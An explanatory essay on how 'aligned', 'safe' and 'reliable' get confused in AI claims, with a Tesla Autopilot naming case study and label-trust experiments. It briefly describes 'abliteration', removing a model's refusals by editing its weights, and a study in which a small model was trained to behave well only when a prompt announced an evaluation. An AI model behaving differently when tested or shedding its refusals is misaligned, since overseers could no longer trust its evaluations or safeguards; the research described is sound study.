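# How Confusing Alignment, Safety and Reliability Distorts Claims About AI

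## What "aligned", "safe" and "reliable" mean, and how one is taken for another

AI companies, regulators and journalists often describe models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as "aligned", "safe" or "reliable". An aligned model, roughly, has the goals and dispositions that its developer or user intends. A safe model poses an acceptably low risk of harm in a stated use. A reliable model does its task correctly and consistently. People test for these properties in different ways, and a model can have one without the others.

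In ordinary use, though, people use these words interchangeably. "Safe" can mean that a chatbot is polite, that its answers are accurate, or that its successors are unlikely to escape human control. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe may assume that its answers about medicines are right, when the company tested only whether it would swear or explain how to make a weapon.

### Five meanings

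Most uses of "safe" and "aligned" mean one of five things. The most familiar is content moderation, meaning training and filters that stop a model from producing offensive, illegal or dangerous material. Much of the technical literature calls a model aligned once it has had this kind of training. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), for instance, applies the word to any model whose developer has trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so that it follows instructions and refuses requests that break the developer's policies. Such a model may still be unreliable. For example, it may refuse to write a racist joke but invent court decisions when a tenant asks about eviction law.

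Reliability means getting the task right consistently, without making up facts. It can survive the complete loss of moderation, as a technique called "abliteration" shows. Stamos (2026) describes the technique in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture at Stanford. Someone records a model's internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, computes the average difference, and subtracts that direction from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes minutes on a home computer's graphics card. The altered model keeps its knowledge and reasoning, and so whatever reliability it had, but it no longer refuses anything.

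Misuse resistance is how well a model withstands attempts to get harmful help from it. These attempts usually rely on a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get round the model's training. A model that refuses every blunt request may still comply with a clever one. Stamos reports that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, complied with 94% of overtly malicious jailbreak requests, against 8% for comparable American models. But a model that resists attackers may be a poor adviser to everyone else. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review of the technology, notes that a model safer against one kind of attack can be more sycophantic in general conversation, agreeing with whatever the user asserts.

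In the strict sense, an "aligned" model has no dangerous goals. The worry is that a capable system will pursue goals of its own and hide them from the people who run it. A model without such goals could still help a poisoner, because it does what its user wants. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that an AI that obeys its user's intentions will obey bad ones too.

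The remaining meaning is low overall risk in use, which depends heavily on what surrounds the model. A model that gets half its facts wrong poses little risk if a game studio uses it to name dragons. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example, in which two clinics run the same model. One clinic passes each question straight to the model and returns its answer. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The first system answers a question about a drug interaction as asked, while the second does not commit to an answer until it has the missing facts. In the paper's notation, deployed behaviour is *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools, interface)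 and *C* is the context (who uses it, for what, and under whose supervision). Testing *M* alone cannot establish how the whole system behaves unless *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference, which is rarely the case in real deployments.

### From the test to the headline

A recurring error begins with a test that supports a claim about one property, such as that a model refuses harmful requests. The result is then announced with the word "safe", which people also use for other properties, such as not misleading users about their medication. Readers who have that second meaning in mind conclude that the model won't mislead them. The error is hard to correct partly because nobody may have said anything false.

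*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), from a team at Huawei, compared 32 models by attack success rate, the share of attempts to extract harmful output that succeed. This measures resistance to misuse, but the paper names the "top-three safest models" and treats a lower rate as stronger "safety alignment". A casual reader could conclude that these models have no dangerous goals, or that a business runs little risk in using them. The three models, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba, may well be the hardest of the 32 to trick with a prompt. But anyone can download their weights and try to strip out their refusals by the method described above, so the test doesn't show whether they are the safest to have in the world.

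Single scores encourage the same confusion. HELM Safety, a public evaluation, averages five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one number that people commonly read as a measurement of model safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). Some evidence suggests that such numbers don't measure a single quantity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings agree consistently across tests of the same capability, but not across tests of the same safety concept. The study does not attribute this to bad test design, since many safety concepts may themselves have several dimensions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that the scores are proxies of proxies, because researchers first reduce an abstract idea of safety to a set of prompts and then reduce the answers to a number. In 68% of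 the benchmarks it surveyed, the test is a single exchange with an isolated model.

Developers' own reports are usually more careful than this, at least in the body. When a company releases a major model, it publishes a system card describing its tests of the model and its decision to release it. A card may cover refusals, invented facts, jailbreaks, signs of hidden goals and dangerous capabilities in separate chapters. But the announcement or summary states the overall conclusion in only an adjective or two.

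Critics make the opposite mistake, unknowingly treating unreliability as a sign of dangerous goals. A chatbot's invented citation is evidence that it is unreliable, but a commentator may take it as proof that the company has lost control of its AI. An earlier example comes from the industry itself. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) quotes a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which observed that language models can be untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful, and concluded from this that they "are not aligned with their users".

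### How the words came to overlap

The terms are confused partly because of their history. Krueger, a researcher on extinction risk from AI and a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, recounts this history in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. Around 2015, people who feared that AI might destroy humanity adopted the phrase "AI safety". Krueger thinks they did this to make their concern respectable by widening it to include problems such as self-driving car crashes. This worked well enough that they needed a new name for the original concern, and at about the same time some of them began using the term "AI alignment". Jha and colleagues also find the first uses of that term in work on highly advanced future systems, around 2016.

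The meaning of "alignment" then shifted in the same way. GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, could do many tasks but did not follow instructions; it continued whatever text it received. Alignment research produced the techniques that turned it into a usable product, and many researchers began to use the word for getting language models to do what we want. Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, separates this from getting them to *want* to do what we want, since an AI can fail at a task because it does not know how. An essay in Reboot, a technology publication, argued that alignment work looked less like a defence against extinction than like the old problem of building something people will pay for. The labels "alignment" and "safety" have now nearly swapped places. One researcher told Krueger they were doing "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", but five years earlier the same person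 might have said the reverse.

Some of the people most worried about extinction prefer "aligned" to "safe". They think "safe" describes only part of the goal, since a system too weak to do anything is perfectly safe but useless, and that the word suggests no risk is ever acceptable. Under one definition used among them, an advanced AI is safe if the chance that its release will kill more than a billion people is at most 50%. Engineers, and people who read "safe" on a product page, would presumably expect a much lower risk.

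Engineers object when alignment takes the place of safety. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) classes "value alignment" as a system requirement, a statement of what a system should do to satisfy somebody's intent. Safety concerns the harm the system may do to others, even when it meets its requirements. For example, a self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane for its next turn. A safety requirement derived from this is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to speed up, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reaches the correct lane meets the first requirement even if it causes a collision. Khlaaf argues that writing good values into the specification does not solve this problem, because complex systems built to well-meant specifications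 still do harm that nobody explored in advance. Khlaaf charges that the conflation has let AI developers "abdicate safety", and that engineering terms used loosely give "a false sense of safety".

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe the whole development as concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for how harm-related concepts widen over time. One of Haslam's examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The concept crept vertically, to milder conduct such as a single unintended act, and horizontally, to new kinds of conduct such as shunning a colleague at work. Fearnley and Habli take their baseline for "safety" from safety science, where a safe system is one free of unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that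 AI safety has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and the end of humanity. It has also crept vertically, they argue, to include low mood and emotional dependence, which are milder than the severe psychological injury that safety engineers used to count. They attribute much of this to the technology. A nuclear plant's control system was closed and engineers understood well how it could fail, whereas a chatbot that talks with millions of people can do kinds of harm that earlier engineers had no reason to consider.

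They take no position on whether the widening of "safety" is progress or decline. A wider concept makes risk assessment more complete and pushes developers to specify which harms they have examined. It also causes disputes. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A wider concept can also help developers pass off gains in general capability as gains in safety, a problem that Ren and colleagues have studied in safety benchmarks.

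This history is in some tension with Krueger's. Fearnley and Habli treat fear of extinction as a late addition to an engineering concept, while Krueger says that fear came first and self-driving cars were added later. Both accounts can be right, because Fearnley and Habli trace the concept of safety and Krueger traces the phrase "AI safety". Neither camp, then, can easily accuse the other of stealing the word.

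### Whether anyone can tell

A company that says "our AI is aligned" leaves out whether anyone can know this, whatever it means by "aligned". Krueger calls the difficulty of knowing the assurance problem, and thinks it is potentially much harder than alignment. Developers train a model by trial and error, much as one trains a dog with treats, rather than writing goals into it, so it is difficult to tell afterwards what goals it has learned. Krueger therefore holds that when a developer calls a model aligned, this means only that it seems aligned to the developer. The word also leaves out how aligned the model is, when no model behaves perfectly and nobody knows how aligned is enough. It also doesn't distinguish between doing what the user intends and sharing the user's values. A translation app only needs to do what its user intends, but an agent with broad control over someone's affairs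 would need much more.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the objection mathematically. Let θ be a hypothesis about how a model is disposed to behave in every situation, and let *E* be a finite set of tests. Each θ implies a probability distribution over the possible results of *E*, and the tests verify θ only if no other hypothesis implies the same distribution. If the model can detect a signal that correlates with being tested, a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only under test can produce identical results on *E*, and no way of scoring those results will distinguish them. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt announced an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied one.

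The theorem applies to models that can react to signs of a test, and to evaluators who see only inputs and outputs. Evidence from inside the model might distinguish models that behave identically in tests. The Llama experiment shows that a model can behave one way under test and another way elsewhere, but not that any commercial model does. Santos-Grueiro also accepts that behavioural tests find real failures and bound a model's behaviour within the range tested. But on behavioural evidence alone, "aligned" can mean little more than "behaved as intended in the tests that we ran". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also warned that techniques that work on present systems but fail on stronger ones could create a false sense of security.

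### The case for a broad meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against confining "safety" to a single meaning. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, which includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as work on terrorism and rogue AI. They argue that a narrow definition hides connections between these harms. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions, for example, because the text it learned from contained both. They also expect that a field that automatically prioritizes future catastrophes will overlook research and experts that could reduce harm now. They add that if "safety" refers only to far-off catastrophe, a company can talk about it constantly while resisting effective regulation.

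In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed the AI safety literature and found a vast amount of work on practical problems with current systems. They fear that equating safety with existential risk will lead people who doubt predictions of such risk to resist safety measures.

The argument is persuasive about what a research field should cover, but less so about whether a product can be called safe. Hate speech is a topic in AI safety, but avoiding it is not enough to make a model safe. If anything, the broad meaning requires a company to rule out more harms before it calls a model safe without qualification, which is one reason many engineers want the word tied to a stated use.

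### Looseness, disagreement and safety-washing

Much of the confusion comes from loose wording, with no intent to mislead, and this may be why a claim goes further than its test supports. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of alignment research on language technology, annotators who classified papers reported substantial variation in how the papers used key terms such as "values", "safety" and "fairness". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) sets out to draw distinctions, yet it defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and then explains that the aim is for systems to operate reliably and in accordance with human intent and values, which brings in reliability and alignment. Nobody stands to gain from this kind of confusion, and asking the writer what was meant would probably clear it up.

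People who define their terms can still disagree about alignment. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a blog essay, argues that alignment is "not about loving humanity" but about "robust reasonable compliance", and acknowledges that others will find some of its theses obviously false. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals called alignment: doing tasks as intended, not worsening undesirable social trends, and not seizing control. These can conflict. Someone who wants tasks done well will see training a model to invent fewer facts as progress. A researcher who fears a takeover may object unless the training comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. More careful wording will not settle this disagreement, though it would let an outsider see which view a claim reflects.

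When critics speak of safety-washing, they usually mean deliberate ambiguity that gives a misleading impression that a product or company is safe, including by presenting capability gains as safety gains. The word is modelled on "greenwashing". *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the internet forum LessWrong, proposed the term for a practice that Scholl expected to spread as alignment attracted money and attention. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron maintains cheaply and spends many millions advertising. Its AI example is a start-up that was training models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl, who knew the company only from its website, guessed that the project did more harm than good. One reader replied that the term had been common among people working on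 AI ethics in 2018, and a few months later it appeared independently in a post on another forum.

Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing, the accusation it is modelled on. Anyone with the data can check an oil company's emissions, but there is no agreed way to make AI safe, so a charge of safety-washing may only be a dispute about method. By Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, a researcher who finds talk of extinction unconvincing and works on biased diagnostic software is doing AI safety. Even a misleading claim may be sincere. Scholl allows that some of the hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, a standard example of greenwashing, come from people who earnestly care. Showing that a company chose an ambiguous word on purpose requires evidence of what the company understood about its own tests when it wrote the announcement, and outsiders seldom have that evidence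 unless a court or a regulator obtains it.

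## Tesla: product names ruled misleading

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made a finding of deliberate ambiguity in a four-year case about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", which Tesla, the electric carmaker, gave to its driver-assistance software. Neither name contains the word "safe", but a misleading name can be dangerous because a driver who takes it literally may stop watching the road.

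### What the software does

Autopilot matches the speed of surrounding traffic and helps steer within a marked lane, according to Tesla's website, as reported in Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. Full Self-Driving also responds to stop signs and traffic lights and can stop the car at them. With either feature on, the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over.

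The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Tesla's features are at Level 2, which means the car controls both steering and speed but the person is still the driver. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida stated in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) that a driver at that level must brake, accelerate and steer as if the system were off, with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road.

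"Full Self-Driving" describes a system near the top of the scale. "Autopilot" is vaguer, and Tesla has long maintained that it refers to the systems in aircraft, which do most of the flying but still need a pilot. Other marketing went further than either name. From May 2021, Tesla's website described the system as designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An earlier commercial stated that the person behind the wheel was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. According to the Florida order, Tesla staged parts of that commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming.

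### The California case

Sources give different start dates for the case. TimesLIVE (2024) reports that the California DMV accused Tesla in July 2022, while the department's announcement of the outcome, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), gives November 2023. Both dates are probably right, because the full title of the case, which appears in Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, refers to a "First Amended Accusation". The DMV seems to have filed the original accusation in 2022 and a revised version in 2023.

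Tesla asked Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge, to dismiss the case. Cox refused in June 2024, held a five-day hearing in July 2025, and in November proposed 30-day suspensions of Tesla's licences to make and to sell cars in California. On 16 December the DMV adopted Cox's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect.

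Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and would keep both licences. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* points out that the DMV's deadline fell on the day Tesla switched Full Self-Driving from a one-time $8,000 purchase to a $99 monthly subscription. Tesla may therefore have had commercial reasons to retire Autopilot, which had competed with the paid product.

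Tesla had sued the DMV four days before the announcement, asking a California court to reverse the order and restore its right to use both names. The suit appears to be still pending as of early December 2026, although Electrek called the announced outcome a settlement that closed the case.

### Why the judge found the names misleading

Cox treated the two names differently. Cox wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably believe a car with Full Self-Driving Capability can travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention", the Daily Dot reported. That belief is wrong, and Cox called the name "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*.

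Cox found that a reasonable person could take "Autopilot" to mean that the car does not need constant attention, but did not find the name unambiguously false. Cox's finding about intent concerned this name, which Cox said belonged to "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberately using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping "some level of deniability". By this reasoning, a company can break the law by using a word that has an innocent meaning, if it chose the word for its misleading meaning.

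Tesla's warnings did not stop either name from being misleading. The DMV had argued from the start that a disclaimer doesn't correct a label it contradicts. This is easy to accept for "Full Self-Driving", because if a note truthfully says that the driver must supervise at all times, the name is false. "Autopilot" is a harder case, since it has two meanings and a note could tell buyers which one applies. But Tesla's other marketing suggested the wrong one. Tesla said that the line about "no action required" described its future plans, but Cox replied that the sentence was in the present tense.

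Electrek also reports that the DMV found Tesla saying different things to the public and to the department, which only an investigator with access to both could have found. Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla's marketing, overstates the result in its headline, which says that Tesla must "stop lying". That is a fair summary of the finding about Full Self-Driving but not of the finding about Autopilot, where Cox's point was that the company had avoided saying anything plainly false.

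### Tesla's defence

Tesla mainly argues that its warnings kept anyone from being misled. In a court filing quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*, the company said it was "impossible" to buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. The Florida order supports much of this. Drivers had to switch on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, from the touchscreen while parked. Each time they engaged it, a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. The owner's manual warned that failure to follow the instructions could cause death.

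Tesla also challenges the DMV's evidence. It says the department called no consumers as witnesses and "relied almost entirely on the testimony of a single law professor". According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla also argues that the DMV produced no evidence that Californians were actually confused. Electrek, however, reports that in the ruling Cox weighed surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims. A survey is evidence of what a name suggests, but it doesn't show that any buyer was still mistaken after reading the warnings.

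Tesla made two further arguments against the DMV's right to bring the case. It argued that the department had known about the names since Tesla introduced them in 2014 and 2016, and had allowed them for years. It also claimed First Amendment protection, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported. Electrek paraphrases the first argument as a claim that Tesla had lied for so long that it should be allowed to continue. That is unfair, since a company that builds a brand for years with a regulator's knowledge has some grounds for complaint when the regulator changes its mind. But fairness to Tesla has no bearing on whether buyers understood the names.

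Tesla's remaining argument was that "no reasonable person" could believe that Full Self-Driving meant a car that fully drives itself. This is close to a defence of puffery, which is praise too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim. That defence might work for "Super Cruise", the name General Motors uses for a similar system, but "Full Self-Driving" is a specific description of what the car does. Tesla also charged thousands of dollars for the feature, which makes it harder to argue that no reasonable customer took the name seriously.

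### What drivers take the names to mean

The best-known evidence on how drivers interpret such names is a survey published in 2019 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. It asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Each driver heard two of the names, without the manufacturer or a description of the system, and then said which activities would be safe while it was on. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or lower for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a driver using Autopilot could safely take a nap, compared with 3% for the others.

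All five systems required the same supervision, so the gap must come from the names or from what people had already heard about them. Autopilot was by far the most famous of the five, and the survey could not separate the effect of its name from the effect of its publicity. The "assist" names did not solve the problem, since up to a third of drivers thought hands-free driving was safe with those systems too. Tesla's defence depends on the survey's main limitation, which is that most respondents had never used the system they were judging, and none saw the warnings that an owner sees.

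Total misunderstanding seems to be less common. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that the car could drive itself. A safety engineer would probably still worry about that 7%, since one driver in fourteen is a lot if they act on the belief. The two surveys also covered different mistakes, because someone can know that a car isn't autonomous and still think it's safe to let go of the wheel.

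The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that the name "Autopilot" is misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control", and that it encourages drivers to rely on the system more than its performance warrants. It noted that other carmakers generally use more cautious words such as "assist". But the evidence about actual owners is weaker than these conclusions suggest. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the crash victims in the Florida lawsuit, said that confusion about Autopilot had caused the crash, but conceded that she had no scientific study or data showing that the name confused users.

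Buyers in California are suing Tesla over its statement that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. A trial judge let them sue as a class, reasoning that thousands of them had probably seen the statement on Tesla's website. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court reversed this decision in October 2026 because the buyers could not show that every member of the class had seen the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was true. A regulator can win by showing what an advertisement would lead a reasonable person to believe, a test similar to the federal standard for deceptive advertising, but a class of buyers may also have to prove who read it.

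### Germany and the rest of Europe

German courts considered the name before California did. The Wettbewerbszentrale, an industry association that litigates against unfair competition, sued Tesla over advertisements that promised "Autopilot included" and "full potential for autonomous driving". In July 2020 a regional court in Munich ruled that these phrases misled buyers, who would expect a car that could drive without human intervention and could lawfully do so on German roads. Tesla appealed, so the ruling is weak authority for what German law allows, but it shows that a court working under different law read the words much as Cox later did.

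In October 2026 Tesla changed the other name in Europe too, and its websites there began to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving". The American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) links the change to Tesla's campaign for approval across Europe. In April, Dutch regulators had approved a more restrictive version of the system than the American one, and had stated that a car with it "is not self-driving". California's regulator accepted the addition of "(Supervised)" as a sufficient correction. It is hard to see how "Full" and "(Supervised)" can both be accurate, and the European name avoids the problem by leaving out "Full Self-Driving".

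### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The Florida lawsuit shows what overtrust can look like. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. McGee pressed the accelerator, overriding the software's 45 mph limit and taking the car to 62 mph, then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

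McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that the driver was responsible at all times, so he was not simply fooled by the name. But he also believed the Tesla would stop for a parked car ahead. The warnings had corrected his larger misunderstanding but not this smaller one, which mattered on that road. Earlier warnings had not changed his habits either. In three months of ownership, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue using Autopilot.

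Tesla's public statements had encouraged confidence in the braking. In 2016 Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the car would recognize any dense object ahead, even "an alien spaceship", and know not to hit it. According to the Florida order, Musk also claimed two days before the crash that Autopilot did not need driver monitoring, but his quoted words are more careful. He expected the car to keep checking for hands on the wheel for "at least six months", and argued that monitoring would stop being useful once the system was "dramatically better, more reliable than a human". Even so, he was inviting listeners to draw a conclusion about safety without supervision from a forecast about reliability, when the cars they owned had not reached that level.

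In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla owed roughly $43 million of the $129 million or so in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages against it alone, for a total of $243 million. The jury heard claims that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. Before the trial the judge, Beth Bloom, had dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation because Benavides Leon and Angulo had never relied on anything Tesla said. The marketing came in mainly through punitive damages, where Bloom allowed the jury to consider statements that arguably misrepresented the system's limits, together with Tesla's failure to confine Autopilot to the roads it was built for. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that choosing the word "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead, as Fortune (2025) reported. The size of the award nonetheless led many people to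 treat the verdict as a judgment on the name.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla, argues that punitive damages are inappropriate when a manufacturer met industry standards, worked to reduce misuse and was less to blame than the driver. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida state court rejected punitive damages over Autopilot on what the group calls materially similar facts. Florida's attorney general has also asked the court to overturn the verdict, with support from Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

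### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Tesla's product names resemble the AI labels "safe" and "aligned" in several ways. Far more people see a short label than read the detailed account of its limits, and the company can point to that account when someone complains. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot was for highways with a fully attentive driver, much as a system card may list failures that a model's announcement leaves out. People who never saw the label can also be harmed when others trust it. If a doctor relies too heavily on a chatbot advertised as safe, the patient may be harmed in much the same way as Benavides Leon was.

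The comparison is weaker when it comes to proof. The DMV could show that "Full Self-Driving" was false without measuring how well the car drove, because Tesla itself warned that a person had to supervise. The SAE scale also gave everybody a common vocabulary. A Level 2 car is not self-driving, however good it is, and if Tesla one day sells a Level 4 car, people will have an agreed way to describe the change.

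"Aligned" has no such scale. As Krueger argues, developers may not know whether their own models are aligned, so their documents may contain no plain admission that a regulator could compare with the headline claim. A judge deciding what a reasonable consumer understands by "aligned" would first have to establish whether the word means anything to consumers. A claim such as "refuses harmful requests" is closer to Tesla's case because it can be tested.

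The word "safe" is hard to apply even to cars. The SAE levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the driver and the system, not how often the car crashes. A Level 2 system can be very safe with an attentive driver, and a Level 5 system could be dangerous. Tesla's supporters can therefore say that Autopilot met the engineers' standards, and the DMV can say that the name broke the law, without either being wrong about the levels. People on both sides also misuse evidence about crashes. Tesla published figures meant to show that its cars were far safer with Autopilot on, but the Florida plaintiffs said these did not reflect the true accident rates. KFI AM 640 reports that Tesla's driver-assistance systems had been in more than 2,800 crashes by January 2026, against 108 for General Motors in second place. Those figures are counts, so we can't tell which system is more dangerous without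 knowing how many miles were driven on each.

The California ruling is therefore a good precedent for AI claims in which a company's label contradicts what the company says elsewhere about its product. It is much less useful when the label is too vague to contradict anything. Cox could call the ambiguity of "Autopilot" deliberate partly because it obscured a definite fact, that the system needed constant supervision. A regulator would have to specify a similar fact about an AI system before accusing a company of using "aligned" to hide it.

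## Experiments on what safety labels do to users' trust

A label too vague to be false can still do harm if it makes people less careful. The surveys on driver-assistance names recorded what people thought a name meant. In experiments on other AI products, some people see a seal, a certificate or a warning and others do not. Most of these experiments measured how much people said they trusted the product, and few measured whether people checked its answers less, which matters more for safety.

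### Overtrust and risk compensation

One way a label could make people less careful is by causing overtrust, in which people check a system less than its error rate warrants. In their classic 1997 account, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and refusing to use automation that would help "disuse". Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, quote Lee and See's standard 2004 definition of trust in automation as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. On this view, trust should match what the system can do. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) applies the idea to AI. People who overestimate a system may watch it less closely, and people who underestimate it may ignore correct answers.

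The other is risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more aggressively. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes this as partly offsetting the benefit of seat belts, but Peltzman concluded that the offset was virtually complete, so that American safety regulation had not reduced road deaths. In 1982 Wilde proposed a general theory, "risk homeostasis", in which people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. If that were right, safety equipment would rarely save lives unless it also changed how much risk people wanted.

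Later evidence supports a weaker claim. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Hedlund's 2000 review found risk compensation in some settings and none in others. It depended on whether people noticed the safety measure, thought it worked, had a reason to behave differently, and controlled the situation. An AI safety label could plausibly meet all four conditions, since companies want people to notice it and users who trust the label can save time by skipping a check. But almost all research on risk compensation is about injury and health, including studies of helmets in youth ice hockey. *Alignment Backfire* extends the idea by analogy to the training of AI models and does not test how users respond to labels.

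People who overtrust a chatbot are mistaken about it, but risk compensation doesn't require a mistake. A driver who speeds up after fitting better brakes may know exactly how good the brakes are. An accurate label can therefore cause risk compensation even when people understand it, and it can cause overtrust if they misread it.

Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of the WebTrust seal, which vouched for an online shop's business and security practices. Consumers who saw the seal expected better products. Houston and Taylor called this the "expectation gap". It is much the same mistake to take a chatbot's "safe" label, earned in a test of refusals, to mean that its facts are right.

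### Seals and certificates on AI products

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. In the first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Half also saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation. On seven-point scales, the label raised belief in the system's competence by 0.95 and intention to use it by 1.10 points. In the second experiment, with 232 people, a plain label raised intention to use the system by 2.21 points, and a label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.46.

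Those are very large effects, but both experiments recruited participants through social media and direct messages. The third experiment recruited 846 people to represent the British population. The label raised their intention to use the system by only about half a point, although it raised trust by between 0.8 and 1 point. Whether the system screened job applications or recommended music made no significant difference. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. In this experiment, participants were told that a panel of experts had verified each labelled system and that each unlabelled one had no certificate, so a small badge on a real product would probably have less effect.

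Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German-speaking adults imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, most of them with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green, and people would pay more for a better colour. Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random and never told participants what a product had to do to earn a green. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust. Products without a label scored about the same as products with a yellow one, which suggests that people assume middling trustworthiness when they have no information. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher responded more strongly to the colours.

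Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, except among those who already trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted assurance based on mathematical verification, although they understood seals for it the least.

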